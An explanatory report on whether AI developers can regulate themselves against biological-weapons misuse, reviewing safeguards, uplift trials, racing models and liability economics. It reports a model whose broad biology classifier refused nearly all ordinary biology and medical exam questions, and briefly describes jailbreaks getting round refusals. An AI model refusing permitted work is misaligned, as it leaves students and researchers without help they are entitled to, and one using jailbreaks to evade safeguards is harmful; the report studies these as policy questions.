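# Can AI firms regulate themselves against catastrophic misuse such as biological weapons, or is public oversight needed?

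## What is the risk, and what would it mean for firms to regulate themselves?

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means the deliberate use of an AI model to kill large numbers of people or do damage on a comparable scale. The model need not malfunction, since it is doing what its user asks. The term also covers cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but much of the debate has been about biological weapons, which are germs or toxins that someone spreads on purpose.

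The companies concerned are frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They now decide largely for themselves how strictly to guard their models against would-be attackers. Some people think this can work, and that firms may even be more cautious than a regulator would require. Others expect competition to make firms less cautious unless governments set and enforce rules.

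### Why biological weapons are the central case

In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines and killed 13 people. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a report of September 2026, people who work on biological risk still cite the attack because they fear that AI could make a similar one easier for another group. Unlike a gas, an infectious disease can spread from its first victims to countries the attacker never went near, so a few people with modest means could in principle do harm far out of proportion to their numbers.

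Biological knowledge is also dual use, meaning that it can be used for good or harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples: makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. A developer cannot simply remove the subject from a model, because doctors, students and drug researchers ask about the same things as an attacker would, and there are far more of them.

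Most victims of an engineered epidemic would be neither owners nor customers of the firm whose model helped to start it. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the firm and its customers an externality. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists harm to third parties among the reasons companies may invest too little in reducing risk. Courts could in theory make the firm bear the cost by awarding damages, but a bad enough epidemic would cost more than any company owns. A firm whose assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause is called judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful.

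The risk depends on how much uplift models provide, meaning how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with a model than without it. The size of this uplift is disputed. Anthropic judged in 2026 that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor significant uplift, while David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists had reached no consensus on the level of risk.

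### How a developer guards a model, and what it costs

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse of a model harder. Developers use several together, expecting each of them to fail sometimes.

Firms start by testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. A conclusive test would mean letting someone build a weapon, so researchers instead give people harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and compare those who have the model with those who have only the internet. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for developers, told The Irish Times that detecting a jump in biological ability would typically take "costly and slow" laboratory experiments. A firm that delays release until it has the results loses that time to its rivals.

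The developer then compares its findings with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its own policy calls for stronger safeguards. This policy, called a safety framework, is a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do about them. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed this threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues record that OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar steps that year. Anthropic also kept the right to remove the protections if further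 tests showed that the model did not need them, and it did not need outside approval either to apply or to remove them.

Developers' oldest safeguard for a model in use is to train it to refuse dangerous requests, which adds little to the cost of running it. Determined users get round refusals with jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that the model complies despite its training.

Classifiers back up a model's refusals. They are separate programs that read requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic designed its own mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, tricks that work reliably on many dangerous questions, rather than to block single well-known facts, because it reasoned that making a weapon takes long and repeated help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original classifiers required 23 per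 cent more computing and refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. The newer system runs a light check on every exchange and a more intensive one only when the first detects possible danger. It flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computing of an intermediate design. In 1,700 hours of testing, hired attackers found no jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all the test questions.

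On those figures, computing is no longer much of an obstacle, and annoyed customers may be a bigger one. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in mid-2026, it set the classifier so broadly that almost every biology question was refused or sent to an older, weaker model. The backlash was swift, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that Vals AI, an outside tester, saw refusals on nearly all biology questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 per cent, and its rank fell from second to 94th. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), the model refused ordinary medical exam questions and routine cases of inherited metabolic disease, but the evaluators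 could not tell from outside whether the biology classifier was the cause.

Anthropic had expected the irritation. It wrote in August that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. By then it had retrained the classifier and cut the diversions by about 85 per cent. A developer that wants to be cautious evidently has some choice between delaying a release and losing goodwill.

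A broad block also shuts out biologists. The usual remedy is trusted access, which gives vetted users abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with the publicly available Fable 5.2, goes only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's specialised biology model has been open to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Vetting takes up the developer's staff time and places many demands on the customer. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must provide proof of identity and affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. They must also answer questions about their controls against misuse by insiders and about a named person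 who oversees access. The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if use of its access in breach of the terms causes harm. A university with a compliance office can meet these demands, but a three-person start-up may go elsewhere.

Developers also monitor accounts after the fact. Slower programs review stored conversations and catch some of what the live classifiers missed, though too late to stop the answer. Anthropic also rewards outsiders who report jailbreaks and pays specialists to look for them on public forums and black markets. Monitoring requires records, which some customers do not want the developer to keep. By default, Anthropic keeps data from use of the Mythos models for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 under the same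 condition because it would have had to hand over its secret questions.

The last safeguard protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A thief who copied them could run the model on other machines with no classifier and no monitoring. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls in 2025. One requires a second person's approval before any employee can reach the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the secure systems, so a thief would need a long time to move files as large as the weights. At the time, 5.2 per cent of the company's staff worked in security and related jobs. The standard did not cover attackers with the resources of a state, and Anthropic did not claim to be able to stop them.

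Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These developers cannot enforce safeguards after release, because classifiers, vetting and monitoring all depend on the model staying on their computers or those of a partner that applies the same controls.

### From company policy to licence

Self-regulation means that firms write and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body. Public oversight means that a public authority sets the rules and can inspect firms and penalise them. Most real arrangements fall between a firm's private promise and a government licence.

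The most private form of self-regulation is a firm's own policy. Anthropic wrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, judges whether it has complied, and amends the text when it sees fit, listing the changes publicly. Such a policy may include a competitor-contingent commitment, a promise of safety measures that applies only if rivals do, or fail to do, certain things.

Firms can go a step further and form an industry body that sets standards for its members. AI developers have the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium that has brought biosecurity experts together to discuss threats and has helped fund a study of uplift. Such a body can spread good practice, but it has no authority over companies that don't join.

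A company can also make public commitments to a government. The G7 countries have a reporting framework, the Hiroshima AI Process, through which developers describe how they manage risk. A firm that breaks such a commitment may be embarrassed, but it does not face a fine.

State compulsion begins with disclosure laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed acts that require large developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Anthropic supported all three. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the form the risks would take to write good detailed rules, and that disclosure would supply the evidence for better ones. A pure disclosure law lets the firm choose its safeguards and requires only that it describe them truthfully.

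Under the strictest form of oversight, a developer needs approval, or at least the absence of a veto, before it releases a model. Amodei now wants something close to this, modelled on the US civil aviation regulator. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain size for four dangers, including biological weapons, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The testers could be officials, or private auditors whom the government licenses and inspects. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends using licensed private auditors and notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before release or blocking their release.

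### The two positions

Supporters of public oversight start with an externality: a careful firm bears the full burden of its safeguards, in delays, staff time and lost customers, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. A less careful rival can take those customers. The Belfer Center finds today's voluntary measures useful but "nonstandardized and vulnerable to competitive pressure". Good intentions do not solve the problem, because the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the policy, and it has no control over a careless competitor. Only a public authority can bind every developer in its territory at once, demand to see the evidence and halt a release. Amodei's support for this view is somewhat more credible because his own company would have to comply, although Anthropic already bears many of the costs that such a law would impose on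 others.

Defenders of self-regulation reply that the people who built a model know it best and can act on that knowledge within weeks. Capabilities change from month to month while major laws take years, as Bengio and colleagues observe, and a rule written too early can lock in a measure that does not work. Regulators also often lack the information to weigh a rule's drawbacks against its benefits, as Amodei also grants. Firms have a selfish reason to be careful, because a disaster traced to one company's model could put that company out of business. Developers have also shown caution in practice. They strengthened their safeguards in 2025 before anyone had shown the need, and Fable 5 turned away medical students' exam questions, a restriction that a regulator probably would not have ordered. On this view, heavy-handed law would slow medical research and might lead companies to do only what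 the rules require.

A good part of the quarrel is about facts:

- How much uplift do models give? If it is slight, the choice of regime matters less for now.
- Does rivalry in fact lead developers to spend less on safeguards, or to weaken promises they have already made?
- How strict are the voluntary safeguards in practice, compared with what a regulator would plausibly require?
- Does one developer's caution protect anybody if an attacker can turn to a laxer company or an open-weight model?
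- When the law left firms in other dangerous trades alone, such as those that make medicines or synthetic DNA, how careful were they?
- Do governments have the knowledge and speed to do better, and can they reach developers abroad?

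## How much do AI models help someone make a biological weapon?

Researchers estimate how much models help by using written questions, planning exercises and harmless laboratory work. Models help a great deal with written questions, but their help with laboratory work has been small, or at least hard to detect. Two 2024 studies, by OpenAI and the research institute RAND, found no clear benefit in planning exercises, but the models they tested are now several generations old.

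### Written questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices hard questions and computer-based problems from eight test sets. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Participants used either several leading models of mid-2025 or the internet alone, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high with models (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to over 17 per cent with models, so they still got most answers wrong.

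On the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory work, novices scored 28 per cent with models and 5 per cent without, while experts scored 22 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and could not consult colleagues, so these scores don't mean that a novice with a chatbot knows more than a virologist. Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49 per cent and novices with models scored 25 per cent.

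On one of the eight test sets, a long virology problem, the models made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving all participants the key scientific paper removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of the help models give novices may come from finding and digesting the right literature. Nearly 90 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly worked, but the figure depends on what participants happened to mention, and they were answering test questions rather than asking for help making a weapon.

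The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best models outperformed PhD-level experts by up to 60 per cent on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. It also found that models were up to 90 per cent better than experts at troubleshooting experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1 model scored 58 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test.

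According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, companies once relied on such tests to rule out danger, since a model that scored below experts was unlikely to help an attacker much. Companies can no longer argue this because models now outscore experts on most of the tests. But a high score doesn't establish that anyone could make a biological weapon with the model's help.

### Laboratory work

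The best evidence on that point is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks teaching themselves tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off. The assessors did not know which samples came from which group.

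Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). On individual tasks the models looked a little more useful. With models, 69 per cent of people succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

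Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter, having no effect, or more than doubling it. Under the model, the probability that AI helps is 85.5 per cent.

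This trial could easily have missed a real benefit to novices, although people sometimes cite it as showing that models don't help them. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but fewer than 7 per cent did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is better evidence against a very large effect, because it would almost certainly have detected a difference if models had made most novices competent.

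Other laboratory evidence is thinner. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was a pilot study that compared novices using a single OpenAI model and the internet with novices using only the internet. The AI Security Institute's results look more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with access to AI models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, and that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. These results needn't contradict the trial, since writing a workable plan is only part of the work.

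### Plans by trained biologists

AI help may be more dangerous in the hands of people with some training than in the hands of novices. Aum Shinrikyo's members included trained scientists, and a biologist who lacks one or two skills is much closer to being able to make a weapon than someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The evidence on people with some training comes largely from Anthropic's own system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models.

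For the April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult piece of virology that was already in the scientific literature. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the work. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the older Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than people with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete plan, and the best still had two critical failures. The groups were small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and six using only the internet. A difference of one failure between models may also mean little, because Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6, though its users could spread the work over four days instead of three.

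Anthropic got its most striking result in June 2026 with Mythos 5, which it offers to the public, with safeguards, as Fable 5. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed ways to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But every team had the model, so there was no control group to show how the same people would have done without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

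Anthropic also asks specialists to rate how much a model would add to an attacker's abilities, from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had also rated Mythos 5 gave Mythos 5.1 the same score or a lower one. Two of three chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. Panels this small can identify a model that is plainly dangerous or plainly useless, but they reveal little about the cases in between.

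### Why tests and trials disagree

Experts write the test questions, and they know which details matter and use the right terms. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. In the 2025 trial, models often gave wrong information for the hardest planning task. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but asked for the correct ones about as often.

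Some of what a novice needs is also hard to put into text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Forty per cent of the people with models never uploaded a picture to one, although on the cell-growing task, people who uploaded more pictures or used the models more did no better. Between the second and eighth weeks, the group with models came to think them less useful, while the group without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

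Anthropic's testers saw something similar among trained people. Mythos 5.1 tended to offer optimistic plans and revise them only when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught the errors, and the others kept them in their plans. This suggests that models may help trained people more than they help beginners, so the lack of large laboratory trials with trained biologists is a serious gap. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

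It isn't clear which method is more accurate. The trial may have understated the danger, because participants had only four hours of training in using models and an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. It may also have overstated the danger, because the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to find premises and materials without attracting attention.

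### Results that arrive late

The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. As of December 2026, the models it tested are more than a year old.

Time is a bigger obstacle to such trials than money. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than its figure for one of the leading written tests. But the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, while a developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year alongside quick tests of each new model. This works only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release, so it doesn't work for open-weight models.

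### Is the danger real yet?

Sceptics can make a good case from these results. In the largest laboratory trial, people with unguarded models, free materials and two months to work did no better on the main measure than people with a search engine. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the group with models to finish the core tasks, against 12 per cent of the others. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat because of the result. Anthropic's planning trials also support the sceptics in one respect, since even trained biologists with better models left critical gaps in their plans. Anthropic gives less weight to impressive test scores because, in its experience, models do worse in real work than in well-specified tests.

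This argument is strongest against the claim that a chatbot can turn anyone into a weapon maker, and weaker as a forecast. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also studied the average novice, whereas a catastrophe might need only one unusually able group. On the present evidence, models probably save trained people considerable time and give beginners some help. Whether that makes an attack more likely depends on things no trial has measured, such as how many people want to carry one out and what currently stops them.

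### A zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls this result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models contain so much relevant knowledge that nobody can rule out the danger, but the trials are too small or too old to establish that it exists.

A firm can use the same evidence to justify caution or release, and Anthropic has done some of both. It could not say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crossed its threshold for help with known weapons, and it guards the model as though it did, the same approach it took with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of weapon, although it had called the same judgment about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models. A less cautious firm could cite the 2025 trial and release a similar model with little protection beyond the model's refusals, without misstating any result.

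The wording of a threshold also leaves room for judgment. In April 2026 Anthropic's higher threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed this threshold, because they made such people more productive in general. It said this was not the danger it had meant, applied a stricter test and said it would probably revise the text. By June the threshold covered only models that could stand in for scarce human experts. The new wording is arguably better, but Anthropic chose it and is also the company being judged.

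A regulator would struggle with the same evidence. A rule based on written tests would cover nearly every leading model, including many that may add little to the danger. If the regulator waited for laboratory trials, developers would have replaced the models by the time it ruled on them. Expert ratings are quicker, but a company would have good grounds to appeal if it lost its licence because of ratings from three chemists who disagreed.

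Because the evidence is so unclear, the burden of proof matters a lot. Officials will rarely be able to restrict a model in time if they must first show that it is dangerous. But if developers must show that a model is safe, they may be unable to release any capable model without strong safeguards. Zhang and colleagues favour something close to the second approach. They want developers and governments either to show that a model doesn't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to put much stronger safeguards in place before wide release. METR wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, and to think in advance about which results should trigger their use. As an example, it suggests that a future trial might find uplift of 15 percentage points, which people could now compare with the low success rates of 2025. Developers and governments have not yet agreed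 on what figure would be too high.

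## Why might competition lead firms to spend too little on safeguards?

When the evidence can support either caution or release, a firm's choice depends largely on which is more profitable. Critics of self-regulation think release usually is, and often call the result a race to the bottom. The phrase covers several problems, some of which would exist even with only one developer. That developer would still have too little reason to spend on safeguards if other people would bear much of the harm (an externality) or if it could not pay for all the damage it caused (making it "judgment-proof"). With competition, a careful firm may also lose the market to a faster one, and its safeguards may achieve little because attackers can use a rival's model.

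### Harm to strangers

A safeguard is worth having if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, where expected harm is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) expresses this as choosing the level of care that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. Here *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident with that much care, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens.

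A firm left to itself, even one that isn't reckless, replaces *L* with the part of the loss that it would suffer. If an epidemic would do $100 billion of damage and cost the firm $5 billion in lost business, the firm gives the disaster a twentieth of the weight the public would.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in the views of 272 people who work on AI, who were asked in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They thought developers and public authorities were most responsible for dealing with the risks, while users and the general public were most exposed to them. They put competition between developers or states among the most severe risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths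 or $100 billion in losses. These are opinions, and the question covered unsafe AI of every kind, so the figure is not an estimate of the danger from biological weapons.

### The limits of lawsuits

The threat of damages would make a firm count the whole of *L*, unless the firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it couldn't pay the full damages. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, and then spend too little on running it safely. Similarly, an AI developer might release a model that it should have held back, and then guard it poorly.

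How much a firm's limited assets weaken its incentive to take care depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It takes more care the more assets it has to lose, and with few enough it takes none. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less than proper care. Its incentive is stronger because meeting that standard removes its liability, so some firms will take proper care even though their assets are smaller than the harm they might do. But a court would need to know what proper care is, and nobody has yet settled how much a model may add to a person's ability to cause harm.

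Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that appeared in a journal the following year, identifies four things that determine whether lawsuits or regulation will work better:

- **Knowledge.** Lawsuits work better if firms know more about the risk than officials do. Developers do know their own models best, although they are also unsure how dangerous those models are.
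- **Ability to pay.** Regulation works better if the harm could exceed what the firm owns, as a severe epidemic almost certainly would.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Victims of an epidemic would have to show that somebody caused it, that the culprit used an AI model, and whose model it was. With an open-weight model on a private computer, there might be no record to find.
- **Administrative costs.** Regulators have to check firms every year, while courts act only when something has gone wrong.

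Shavell concludes that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Shavell (2012) later gives some support to relying on negligence law instead, showing that it is inherently cheaper to enforce than regulation because nobody has to examine a firm's conduct until harm occurs. This saves money when accidents are common. But if a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, a court might never examine the firm's safeguards, and any examination would come too late to prevent the disaster.

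### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster leaves every team with nothing.

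A successful AI is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* with *n* teams. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the teams choose this level of safety, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

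With two teams, and with the enmity between them (*e*) and the importance of skill relative to risk-taking (*μ*) both equal to 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero. Skimping on precautions also becomes less attractive as *μ* rises.

The race becomes more dangerous when all the teams know everyone's capability. With two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Adding more teams usually increases the danger too, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

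These percentages are not forecasts for AI companies. The model assumes a race with a single finish line, but real developers release new products every few months. In the model only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas a real attacker could use the second-best or fifth-best system. The model also assumes that safety measures always slow developers down, which is true of waiting for laboratory trials but less true of classifiers, which now need little computing power. However, teams in the model take risks even though they would suffer the full harm of a disaster. Real firms would bear only part of that harm, so in this respect the model understates their incentive to take risks.

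### The trouble with being careful alone

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, describes safety as a collective action problem. Companies might all be better off if everyone took care, but each may lose too much by taking care while the others don't.

Askell and colleagues write that firms can cooperate more easily when they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, and lose a lot if nobody does. They add that cooperation is easier when a firm loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by refusing when others cooperate. They suggest that people can underrate the chances of cooperation by thinking about who is ahead instead of what everyone stands to gain or lose.

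OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) lists four ways to improve the odds of cooperation: explaining the risks and benefits, working together on technical problems, being more transparent, and rewarding firms that meet standards. Transparency about safeguards may reassure rivals, even though information makes races more dangerous in the race model. The information in that model is about capability, and a firm that reveals how close it is to a breakthrough may make its rivals hurry.

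### Two firms and a $50 million safeguard

In a hypothetical case, two firms each have a 0.1 per cent chance every year that someone will use their model to cause a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year from each firm's model, or $200 million in total.

Safeguards cost each firm $50 million a year and stop every attack through its own model. If both firms adopt them, the world avoids $200 million of expected harm for $100 million. But if only one does, 80 per cent of the attackers it blocks switch to the other firm's model. Expected harm then falls by only $20 million, to $180 million, at a cost of $50 million.

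What each firm will do depends on which losses it counts:

| Losses the firm counts | Saved by adopting if the rival has no safeguards | Saved by adopting if the rival has them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm through its own model, up to $20 billion | $20 million | $36 million | Declines either way |
| All harm through its own model | $100 million | $180 million | Adopts either way |
| All harm to anyone, through either model | $20 million | $180 million | Adopts if the rival seems likely enough to |

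The first firm seeks profit and can lose at most $20 billion, perhaps because that is all it is worth. Safeguards save it less than they cost, whatever its rival does. An agreement between two such firms would not help, because each would pay $50 million to save itself $20 million, so both are better off without safeguards. The public would want both firms to adopt them, but it has no say in the decision.

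The second firm also seeks profit, but it must pay for all the harm done through its model and can afford to. It adopts the safeguards without waiting for others to act. If both firms must pay for such harm, the result is the best one for the world. If courts cannot hold the rival liable, the liable firm still spends its $50 million on safeguards, but most attackers go elsewhere.

The third firm cares about everyone's losses. If it alone adopted safeguards, it would spend $50 million to prevent $20 million of harm, and the money would do more good elsewhere. Once its rival has safeguards, however, attackers turn to the firm's own model, so the same $50 million prevents $180 million of harm. If the two firms decide at the same time, a 19 per cent chance that the rival will adopt safeguards is enough to justify the spending, or about 44 per cent if the safeguards cost $90 million.

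If a public-spirited firm competes with a profit-seeking firm that can lose only $20 billion, the profit-seeking firm will decline to add safeguards. The public-spirited firm foresees this and declines too. An outsider sees two unguarded models and cannot tell the firms apart. Managers who say they would add safeguards if their rivals did may be telling the truth, but profit-seeking managers also have reason to say this.

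Now suppose that the firms compete for customers, that safeguards annoy some users, and that a firm which adopts them alone loses $60 million of profit to its rival. Adopting alone now costs $110 million and saves only $100 million, so even the fully liable firm declines. It would still adopt if its rival did, because adopting would then save it $180 million. Full liability was enough without competition, but now the firm also needs some assurance that its rival will adopt. Most of the $60 million is a transfer from one firm to the other, not a loss to society.

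### Different failures need different remedies

A profit-seeking firm with too little to lose needs a reason to count other people's losses, and appeals to cooperate or news that its rival is careful won't give it one. In the example, leaving out the lost customers, a firm would adopt safeguards on its own once it had $50 billion at stake, or about $28 billion if its rival had already adopted them. The largest developers may have that much to lose, but smaller ones may not.

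Shavell discusses several ways to increase how much a firm stands to lose. The law could extend liability to a parent company or to shareholders, which works if they can control what the firm does. It could require a minimum level of assets, but this would shut out some small firms that could pay for the harm they would cause on average, though not for the worst case. It could also require insurance or threaten managers with prison. The choice between negligence and strict liability can matter too. If the safeguards removed only half of the risk, a firm adopting them alone under strict liability would need $100 billion at stake before they paid for themselves. Under negligence, $50 billion would be enough if a court accepted the safeguards as proper care.

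A public-spirited firm already takes other people's losses into account, so a larger fine would change its behavior little. It needs a good reason to expect that its rival will adopt safeguards too. Publishing safeguards, letting outsiders inspect them, or signing a joint agreement could provide that reason, and an industry body could arrange all of these. Self-regulation is therefore most likely to work among firms that already care about the public. It does much less to change firms that don't, and one such firm can be enough to make it fail.

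A legal requirement that covers both firms addresses both failures, because it makes the profit-seeker act and assures the public-spirited firm that it won't be acting alone. But Shavell points out that safety rules are only as good as the regulator's ability to design them. A firm that obeys the rules also doesn't have to pay for any remaining harm, so it may still release a product that should have stayed in the laboratory. Governments can face the same problem as firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes countries that drop safety rules for fear of falling behind one another.

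Of these remedies, only the legal requirement does much about a firm that misjudges the risk. If a fully liable firm believes that its chance of causing a catastrophe is 0.02 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, it expects safeguards to save it only $20 million and decides not to pay for them. The evidence on biological uplift is unclear enough that a sensible person could hold either belief. The less worried firm will release its model first, and it may be the one that has misjudged the risk.

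### Why a firm might be careful anyway

AI firms adopt some safeguards even under competition. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most risk management was still voluntary. A framework costs much less than a safeguard, but several of these companies also added protections that no law required, so something must be counteracting the pressure to underspend.

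Concern for its reputation could give a company more reason to spend on safeguards, because a scandal can drive away customers and investors even if it never reaches a court. The company then risks losing the full value of its business, which for a fast-growing company may be far more than the assets a court could seize. But this loss is limited, as damages are, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. In the example, the $20 billion could already include the loss of every customer.

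The risk of losing staff may also push firms to spend on safeguards. Leading AI researchers are scarce, and some worry about catastrophe, so a developer that looks careless could lose people to one that doesn't. This works only while enough researchers care and a more careful employer exists. But researchers also leave for higher pay or more interesting work, which a firm ahead of its competitors can offer.

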